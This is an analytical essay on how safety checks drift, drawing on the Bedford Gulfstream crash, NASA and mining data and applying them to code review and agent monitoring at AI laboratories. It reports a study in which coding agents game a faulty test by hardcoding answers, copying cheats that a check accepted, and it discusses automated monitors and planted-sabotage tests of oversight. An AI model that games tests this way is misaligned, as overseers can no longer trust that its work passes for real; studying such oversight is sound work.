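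In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). It could get better evidence of whether checks are slipping by asking staff every few months how often they approve code they have not read.

### Bigger changes, fewer comments

Open-source projects provide firmer numbers, though they are not the laboratories' private code. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents commonly wrote code, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI use from traces such as the signature some tools leave on a code change.

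The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The lines and comments per change follow from the researchers' monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged changes that a human reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
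| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest, mostly because the changes were longer. Changes without detected AI use were 65% longer, and those with it were more than twice as long, while reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change. Reviewers commented about equally often on changes with and without signs of AI.

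It is hard to say how much of this is due to people taking less care. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and AI reviewers may have made some of the comments that people used to make. But if the extra lines needed as much scrutiny as the old ones, comments per change should have risen, and they fell. New projects don't explain the decline, because the rates also fell, to 36% and 52%, in 332 repositories that were active throughout.

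The group without detected AI use is also a poor control, since many AI tools leave no trace. Its lower comment rate may partly reflect undetected AI-written code.

### Why the gap in coverage disappears

In June 2026, people reviewed 79% of changes without detected AI use and 71% of changes with it. When Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors, both figures came to 78%.

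Two invented projects show how this can happen. Project A has 50 regular contributors and reviews 80% of all its changes. Project B has two regular contributors and reviews 40%. Each project reviews AI-written changes at the same rate as ordinary ones. Project A merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-written ones, while Project B merges 100 of each.

Across both projects, people reviewed 76% of the ordinary changes (760 of 1,000) but only 60% of the AI-written ones (120 of 200). The gap exists only because half of the AI-written changes come from B, where people review less of everything. If we instead average the two projects' review rates and weight them by number of contributors, A counts 25 times as much as B, and the rate is 78% for both kinds of change.

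The real gap probably has a similar cause, with small teams merging a lot of AI-written code and reviewing relatively little of it. The weighted figure is better for judging whether a typical contributor's project is more lenient toward AI-written code, but the pooled figure better measures how much code nobody else has looked at, which matters more to its users.

Human review has declined, however, for accounts that submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, by which time the accounts produced a much larger share of all changes. Overall review coverage fell from 76% to 68%, but it stayed at 77% when these accounts were excluded.

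Most of this fall seems to come from projects that joined the sample later, so it may not mean that any project changed its habits. In the repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' changes in June 2026, about the same share as in early 2024.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues think the laboratories should test understanding directly. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent experts pick a piece of research, study it without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible have to explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and how they reached their conclusions. They may use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because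 the whole field lacks that knowledge.

If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of everything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

In one of their fictional examples, a program runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program replaces an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the others, so a crashed run could beat one that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit despite its perfect review records.

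A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a share *p* of projects would fail an audit and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Auditors would have a 99% chance with 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, but would need 45 audits for a 90% chance if only 5% would. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous gap.

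The main objection is that human understanding may not be what keeps the work safe. An AI reviewer might find more errors than a person who can explain the design perfectly. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate alone, so it can't replace human understanding yet. This is a reasonable default, but they haven't shown that audits would reduce errors either. In their other example, an engineer discards an odd test result for reasons that don't hold up, but the team still passes the audit because the engineer understands the flaw when asked about it. A trial should therefore also check whether teams that do well on audits let through fewer serious errors.

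The audits could drift too. After preparing, auditors may decide that a meeting is unnecessary and write a short report instead. A laboratory in a hurry would probably welcome more of those reports each year. To counter this, the proposal includes random selection, which auditors can't waive, and a board that tracks how often they skip the meeting. No laboratory has yet tried any part of the proposal.

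### Steps that the laboratories approved

In Dekker's account, the organisations meant to prevent accidents approve each step toward them. The clearest recent change to a check at Anthropic is that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. Anthropic links this to improvements in the quality of Claude's work. A retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai.

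Those bugs had all got past the existing checks, so the reviewer adds protection as long as people keep reading as carefully as before. Suppose people used to catch 90% of dangerous errors. If the AI reviewer catches a third of the rest, the share that escapes falls from 10% to 6.7%. But if people read a little less carefully because Claude has already looked, and catch only 85%, the share that escapes is back at 10%. Before letting people stop reviewing, the company would also need to know how many of the bugs they catch would get past Claude, which the retrospective test can't measure.

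According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage by exception and rely on automatic reviews. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. If climbing the ladder is company policy, it isn't drift in the strict sense, because somebody has chosen the end point. But the ladder only describes how much work to hand over, so people could climb it deliberately and still lose track of their safety margin.

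The same shift appears in how Anthropic oversees its agents. IT之家 reports that an automatic system examined over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person.

Some automation is unavoidable because people can't read a billion decisions, but this arrangement relies heavily on the AI's ranking. Anthropic could test the ranking by having people also read a random 50 of the remaining transcripts each week. If they found nothing serious in the first week, up to about 6% of the remaining transcripts, or 6,000, could still be serious. After a year with no serious findings, that limit would fall to about 0.12%, or 115 a week.

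Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much they automate. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has named a level at which those figures would trigger a limit. Without such a level, people will tend to compare each new figure with the last, as they did with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines.

### Checks that became stricter

Some checks have become stricter. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI announced that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

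Cook and Rasmussen would expect checks to tighten like this after a scare, then gradually loosen in the quiet period that follows. OpenAI could guard against the loosening by keeping the evidence from its first few reviews and comparing evidence from later reviews with it.

Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The research group METR has already spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

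That is more scrutiny than the company faced before, but readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

The laboratories' leaders also still say that people must stay in control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the industry "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI unsupervised. He was responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI that laboratories agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.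 The proposal resembles Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary explicit. The hard part will be defining "well enough" so that a company under pressure still interprets it as everyone did when they agreed to it.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

When AI reviews the work of other AI, a wrong approval may do more damage than letting through one bad change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy a cheat after seeing it in a teammate's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

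Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and report the problem if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

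| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is too large to dismiss. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 171 of 172 cheats were rejected. This failed to stop the cheating because the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents who saw it cheated anyway.

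In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, without having seen another agent cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the work was labelled "accepted". The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when the cheat an agent saw was marked as accepted. After a warning,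 82% of these agents still cheated, compared with 20% of those who saw a cheat with no label.

In one important way, this resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, where each safe return made damage to the O-rings look more acceptable. Here, a label from an automatic check did much the same for a forbidden trick. Some agents cited the earlier acceptance as justification in their written reasoning. Such reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model's behaviour, but the experiments that changed only the label also suggest that the label influenced what the agents did.

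The differences are at least as important. NASA's engineers took years to accept the damage, mostly followed their procedures and ran tests to justify each decision. The agents broke an explicit rule, often after seeing a single example of cheating. The example also contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, so some of the copying may have had little to do with the group's approval. This would help explain why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

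Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The agents' habit of cheating faded quickly once they could no longer see the accepted cheat, whereas an organisation's bad habits can outlast the people who started them. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A laboratory could therefore stop much of the spread by starting its agents afresh, provided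 that the accepted cheat isn't still in the shared code, where the next agent will read it.

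## What traces does drift leave before an accident?

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned. All seven people on board died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons still so that wind can't damage them while the aeroplane is parked. With the lock on, the pilots couldn't lift the nose to take off.

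They should have discovered this before they left the parking area. After starting the engines, one of the pilots is supposed to move each control as far as it will go in both directions. Investigators could tell how often this crew had done so from a memory card on the aeroplane, which held data from its last 176 take-offs, all by the same two pilots. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the crew had checked all three controls before only two of the 175 earlier take-offs, and one or two of the controls before another 16.

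The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists those 18 take-offs by number. Eight were among the first 14 on the card, and the crew never did a complete check after take-off 14. The average position of the 18 is about 51. If they had been spread at random among the 176 take-offs, the expected average would be about 88, and an average as low as 51 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The crew was therefore probably still cutting back on the check during the nine months of the recording.

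The card doesn't show when the decline began. Both pilots completed refresher training about three weeks after the recording started, so the early checks may have been a brief improvement in a habit that had lapsed long before. But according to a contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier, that crew member did a complete check before each of their flights.

The NTSB calls this "procedural drift", a term it takes from Dekker. Pilots who repeat a check for years and never find anything may come to think it unimportant. These two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, whereas pilots at a large airline keep flying with new colleagues, which makes it harder for a private habit to take hold.

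Nobody seems to have looked at the card for this purpose until after the crash. The operator had one aeroplane, three staff and no programme for monitoring flight data. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure crews followed procedure, was one of the two pilots. The company had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditor observed no flights because none took place during the audit.

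Skipping the check did not make the crash inevitable. With the gust lock on, a mechanism should have kept the pilots from opening the throttles more than 6 degrees, but on nine other Gulfstream IVs the throttles could move three to four times that far. After the pilot in command first said that the lock was on, the crew could have abandoned the take-off at any point in the next 11 seconds or so and still stopped on the pavement.

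### The same check on 143,756 flights

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how often other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015.

| Check before take-off | Bedford crew, 176 take-offs | Other crews, 143,756 flights |
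|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82% |
| Partial | 9% | 16% |
| None | 90% | 2% |

Crews skipped at least part of the check on 25,381 flights, and presumably almost all of those flights ended normally. Skipping it does harm only if something is preventing the controls from moving freely and the crew doesn't notice in another way, so a pilot could skip the check for a whole career without encountering the problem it is meant to catch.

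The Bedford pilots were extremely unusual compared with these crews, though the NTSB had suggested they might not be. But only about 1% of business operators monitored their flight data, and those operators may well have been more careful than the rest, so there could be many more crews like the one at Bedford among the operators that didn't.

The crash seems to have made some crews more careful for a while. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the crash and 1.47% afterwards, with a low of 0.91% about five months later. By December 2015 it was back to 2.03%, the three-year average. Cook and Rasmussen would expect a temporary drop like this after a scare, although the share had been 6.29% in January 2013 and may have been falling anyway. The share of partial checks did not change significantly.

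The memory card exposed a gap between procedure and practice. Drift can also leave traces in the written rules, the effort people put into a check, the number of errors they catch, and the number of problems they report.

### Changes to the written rules

Old versions of a rule are an easy source of evidence of drift, because an organisation usually has them already. Somebody only has to compare the latest version with the first, which nobody did for the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines.

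Waivers, which let people set a rule aside in a particular case, can also be traces of drift. In 1985, after more O-ring damage, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on shuttle launches, so somebody had to resolve it or waive the constraint before each flight. The manager of the booster project regularly waived it. A list of waivers, with their dates and how often each has been renewed, can show that an exception has become the normal way of working.

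However, a long list of waivers may only mean that the rule is bad. And if somebody rewrites the rule so that nobody needs a waiver, the list becomes empty, even though the rewrite may be a larger change than all the waivers together.

AI companies could keep a similar history. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far these companies have automated their own research and how well people still oversee it. One is a regularly updated list of what AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. A company that kept every version could count the actions that once needed a person's approval and no longer do. It would still need other evidence to tell whether people properly review the actions they approve.

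### Gaps between procedure and practice

Few workplaces have a equivalent of a flight recorder, but observers can watch people work. Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights and promise not to punish pilots for what the observers see. The NTSB cites data from more than 20,000 such flights between 1996 and 2013. On 49% of them, the crew intentionally deviated from procedure at least once.

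With a figure that high, we can learn very little about a particular crew from one departure. It would be more useful to know how often crews leave out a specific step, and whether they leave it out more often than they did two years ago.

People also behave better when somebody is watching. The NTSB thought that an auditor on the Bedford aeroplane might not have seen how much the crew usually skipped. Observers therefore probably underestimate the gap between procedure and practice. They can still detect a change in that gap if people react to being observed in much the same way each time.

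In refineries and chemical plants, managers often count the safety-critical inspections that are past their due date. A growing backlog is a useful warning because it can appear long before anything leaks. Managers can also find it in the plant's maintenance records, without anyone having to observe the work.

But managers can make a backlog disappear without doing more inspections. Suppose a plant has 600 pressure relief valves, must inspect each one every 12 months, and has enough staff for 500 inspections a year. It falls another 100 inspections behind every year. Then a manager extends the interval to 15 months. The plant now needs only 480 inspections a year, so the backlog starts to shrink, even though staff still do 500 inspections a year and each valve still waits more than 14 months on average. Anyone who sees only the number of overdue inspections will think the plant is catching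 up.

The count also gives a valve inspection that is one day overdue the same weight as one that is a year overdue. A manager can improve the figure within days by having staff do the quick inspections first and leave the difficult ones, which may matter most.

### Signs of effort

The Bedford aeroplane also had a cockpit voice recorder, which captured no mention of a checklist in the roughly 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the aeroplane's arrival at the runway. The pilots were supposed to complete five checklists before take-off. The NTSB acknowledged that one of them could have gone through some of the lists silently, but the flight data showed that they had not done the control check, because nobody had moved the controls through their full range. Silent approvals and a falling number of comments in code review leave a similar doubt, since a reviewer can check code without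 commenting.

A manager can use timestamps to find checks that were too quick to have been done properly, but not to confirm that slower checks were good. If a nurse signs for 12 syringes within a minute, she can't have recalculated the doses. If she takes an hour, she may have been careful, or she may have stopped partway through to help a patient.

Long runs of approvals are common even when reviewers check carefully, if most of the work is fine. A reviewer who rightly rejects one change in ten has a 12% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. If only one change in 50 should be rejected, she has a 13% chance of approving the next 100. A long run is evidence of poor checking only if we know roughly how many bad changes to expect in it.

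Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers have on their screens, so that companies can track how much time they spend reviewing AI output. They point out that this would miss thinking away from the computer and how hard a person is concentrating, and that staff may have privacy concerns. Reviewers who know what their managers count may also try to raise the measured numbers, for example by leaving a file open while they read email if the measure is minutes, or by asking an AI to write comments if it is comments.

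### Planting errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch is better evidence of drift than the effort they spend, because a reviewer who has found a faster way to catch the same errors hasn't lowered the standard. Nobody normally knows how many errors reviewers missed, but someone who plants errors in the work beforehand can count how many of those get through.

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. This gives the airport a continuing record of the share of fake threats that screeners catch during real shifts, not only in training. The fake images also make threats appear more often, which should itself help screeners notice them.

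The record covers only how well people read the images, not whether a colleague then searches the bag properly. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stock pictures and so catch more of the fake threats but no more of the real ones.

Chan and colleagues propose a version for AI laboratories. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, insert a hidden weakness into code or manipulate test results, and would count how many attempts its oversight caught. The test would have to run in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems to prevent real damage, which makes it less realistic. It also wouldn't show how often an AI would try such things without being told to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that the proposal mainly tests automated monitoring, not whether people understand the work.

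### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose an office manager tests the checkers every month by planting errors, and investigates if the number they catch falls to a set level. The checkers normally catch 90% of the planted errors, but then slip to 75%. The table compares three versions of this test, assuming that the planted errors are equally hard to find and that the checkers catch or miss each one independently.

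| | 10 planted errors | 50 planted errors | 50 planted errors, stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager investigates if the checkers catch | 6 or fewer | 38 or fewer | 39 or fewer |
| Monthly chance of a false alarm (they still catch 90%) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Monthly chance of a justified alarm (they now catch 75%) | 22% | 62% | 74% |
| Average wait for a justified alarm | 4.5 months | 1.6 months | 1.4 months |

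With 10 planted errors a month, the manager will usually see nothing wrong in the first month after the slip. The chance that six months will pass without an alarm is more than one in five, even though the checkers are now missing two and a half times as many errors as before. With 50 planted errors a month, she will probably notice within two months.

Planting 50 errors a month is a lot of work, though. At the lower standard, the checkers miss 12 or 13 of them, and somebody has to remove each one before it does harm. On a hospital ward, a planted syringe that nobody remembered to remove could harm a patient.

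A good overall result can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose five of the 50 planted errors are of one dangerous kind, and the checkers stop catching any of those but still catch 90% of the others. They will then catch about 40 or 41 errors in a typical month, and the alarm at 38 or fewer will go off in only about 16% of months. The manager should therefore count the errors she fears most separately, and plant a larger share of them than occurs naturally.

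### A baseline that drifts too

In that example the standard slipped all at once, but drift is gradual. Suppose the share of errors the checkers catch falls by 1.5 percentage points every quarter, from 90% to 75% over ten quarters. The manager plants 150 errors a quarter and investigates if the checkers catch at least 15 fewer than the baseline.

If she keeps the original baseline of 135, she has about an 85% chance of an alarm by the end of the seventh quarter, and one is almost certain by the tenth. If she instead resets the baseline every quarter to the latest result, so as to compare like with like, the checkers catch only two or three fewer than the baseline in a typical quarter, which is well within chance variation. She then has only about a 30% chance of any alarm in the two and a half years.

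Both versions use the same data and threshold, but the second manager mistakenly compares each result only with the one before. Her computer may well make this comparison for her if it automatically treats the most recent quarter as normal.

A manager can have good reasons to reset a baseline. The work may have become harder, or the person who plants the errors may have become better at hiding them. She should still keep the old baseline, write down why she changed it, and have a few checkers try both the old and new errors to see how much of the difference comes from the errors themselves.

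### Errors that come to light later

Companies can also learn from errors that nobody planted. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how somebody monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects people found. It would also record how severe each defect was and when people found it, which could be during review, between review and use, or only once the work was in use. The company would then report the share of items with defects and the time it took to find them, for each level of severity.

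If defects become more common even though people review the work as thoroughly as before, the work needs more oversight than it used to. If the work is no worse but people find more of the defects after review, the review has probably weakened. Distinguishing these cases requires recording both the defects and the kind of review, so the proposal is more useful than a count of bugs.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Much of the work is part human and part AI-generated, so companies would need a way to label the AI-generated parts. "Human review" can mean a quick glance or a detailed audit. Checks developed to catch human mistakes may be worse at catching an AI's, which would make AI-generated work look better than it is. Companies may also be reluctant to publish figures that expose weaknesses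 in their oversight.

Recent work can also seem to have fewer defects than older work because people have had less time to find them. Suppose that every month people find 20% of the defects that are still hidden. They will have found 93% of the defects after a year, but only 49% after three months. Work from three months ago will then seem to have about half as many defects as work from a year ago, even if the two are equally bad. A company can avoid this by comparing only the defects that people found in each item's first three months. It would still need to check whether people had become slower to find defects.

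The share of known errors that were found by users can mislead in a similar way. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors and users notice 10 of the other 40, users account for only 14% of the known errors, although 40% of all errors got past review. If users noticed fewer errors, the share would fall and review would seem to be working better.

*Comprehension Audits* objects that defect counts are lagging indicators, available only after the work is damaged, and that Chan and colleagues don't name a level at which a company must act. The lag is a serious limitation for rare and severe defects, because a company that waits to count several may act too late. The missing level is easier to fix, because a company could choose one for each kind of defect before it sees any results, as the manager does with her planted errors, and then publish every later change.

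### When people stop reporting problems

The number of reported problems sometimes falls because there are fewer problems. But people also report less when they have got used to a problem, when they expect trouble for reporting it, or when nothing happened after their last report.

In its manual, the Bedford operator told staff to report hazards openly and promised not to punish them for doing so, but it also warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures. Both pilots habitually skipped the control check, and one was the chief pilot, so it is hard to see who would have reported the habit, or to whom. A lack of reports would therefore not have shown whether this crew was doing the check.

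Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues note in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026) that injury figures are prone to under-reporting, especially when a company ties bonuses or other incentives to them.

More reports don't necessarily mean more danger, either. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang point out that reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds.

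One way to interpret a fall in reports is to compare problems people can keep quiet about with problems they can't. On the invented ward, a nurse can easily not report a wrong dose she noticed in time, but the pharmacy will know how many replacement vials the ward asked for. If reports of wrong doses fall by half and requests for replacements stay the same, the nurses are probably making as many mistakes as before and reporting fewer of them.

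### Do minor incidents predict major ones?

Even an accurate count of minor incidents is a useful warning only if it is related to the risk of a major accident. In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, and they still judge their safety largely by their injury rates. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio.

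Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 American mines by checking whether a mine with more incidents one year was more likely to have a death the next. The table gives the increase in the odds of a fatal year for each additional incident the year before.

| Type of incident | On its own | After adjustment for hours worked and the other types |
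|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 563% | 37% |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% | 1% (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 19% | 1% (could be chance) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 8% | 2% |

Most of the apparent warning disappears after the adjustment. A mine with 1,000 workers will have more cut hands and more deaths than one with ten, even if both are equally careful. Still, two of the four relationships remain. The incidents without injury included roof falls, fires and explosions, which can easily kill people, so it makes sense that they were more informative than ordinary injuries. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also uses data on American mines and finds, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths at the same mine the following year.

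Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed the rate of recordable injuries, a standard measure that counts a death and a minor cut as one injury each, over 17 years and more than three trillion hours of work. They found no discernible association between this rate and deaths, and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random.

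The second finding is less surprising given how much injury counts vary by chance. A company whose underlying level of safety produces an average of four recordable injuries a year will have one or none in about 9% of years and seven or more in about 11%. Its managers might well celebrate a low year and order an inquiry after a high one, although the work has not changed.

Barnett and Wang found that, between 1990 and early 1996, major US airlines with more incidents had slightly lower death rates. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. This is weak evidence that incidents are harmless, because there were only a few major airlines and very few fatal accidents. Barnett and Wang's own test of a similar period also found that differences between the airlines' death rates could easily be due to chance. If those differences are mostly luck, even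 a good measure of an airline's safety won't predict them well.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Hallowell and colleagues tested a single rate that consists mostly of minor injuries, whereas Yorio and Moore separated incidents by severity and found that the minor injuries added almost nothing. Both results suggest that a warning is more useful if it involves the same hazard as the accident to be prevented. For example, a small fire might be a much better indicator of explosion risk than a sprained ankle.

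In 2023, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell introduced a measure that follows this principle, and Bayona and colleagues later compared it with companies' injury records. In 31 utility and construction organisations, trained safety staff looked for hazards with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of an adult falling two metres. They recorded whether each one had a safeguard that would still work if somebody made an unrelated mistake. Organisations that controlled more of these hazards had lower rates of serious injury and death over long periods.

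This could be because well-run companies are good at both, and the data cover only 31 organisations. The ordinary injury rate was also informative, since companies with fewer past injuries tended to control their hazards better. But measuring hazard control has a practical advantage, because an observer can see that a trench has no support before anyone is hurt.

People who check others' work could choose their warnings in the same way. On the invented ward, a missing date on a chart and a tenfold overdose that one nurse caught at the last moment would each count as one incident. The overdose is much closer to the accident its staff fear, and the most useful detail to record is how many earlier checks had failed.
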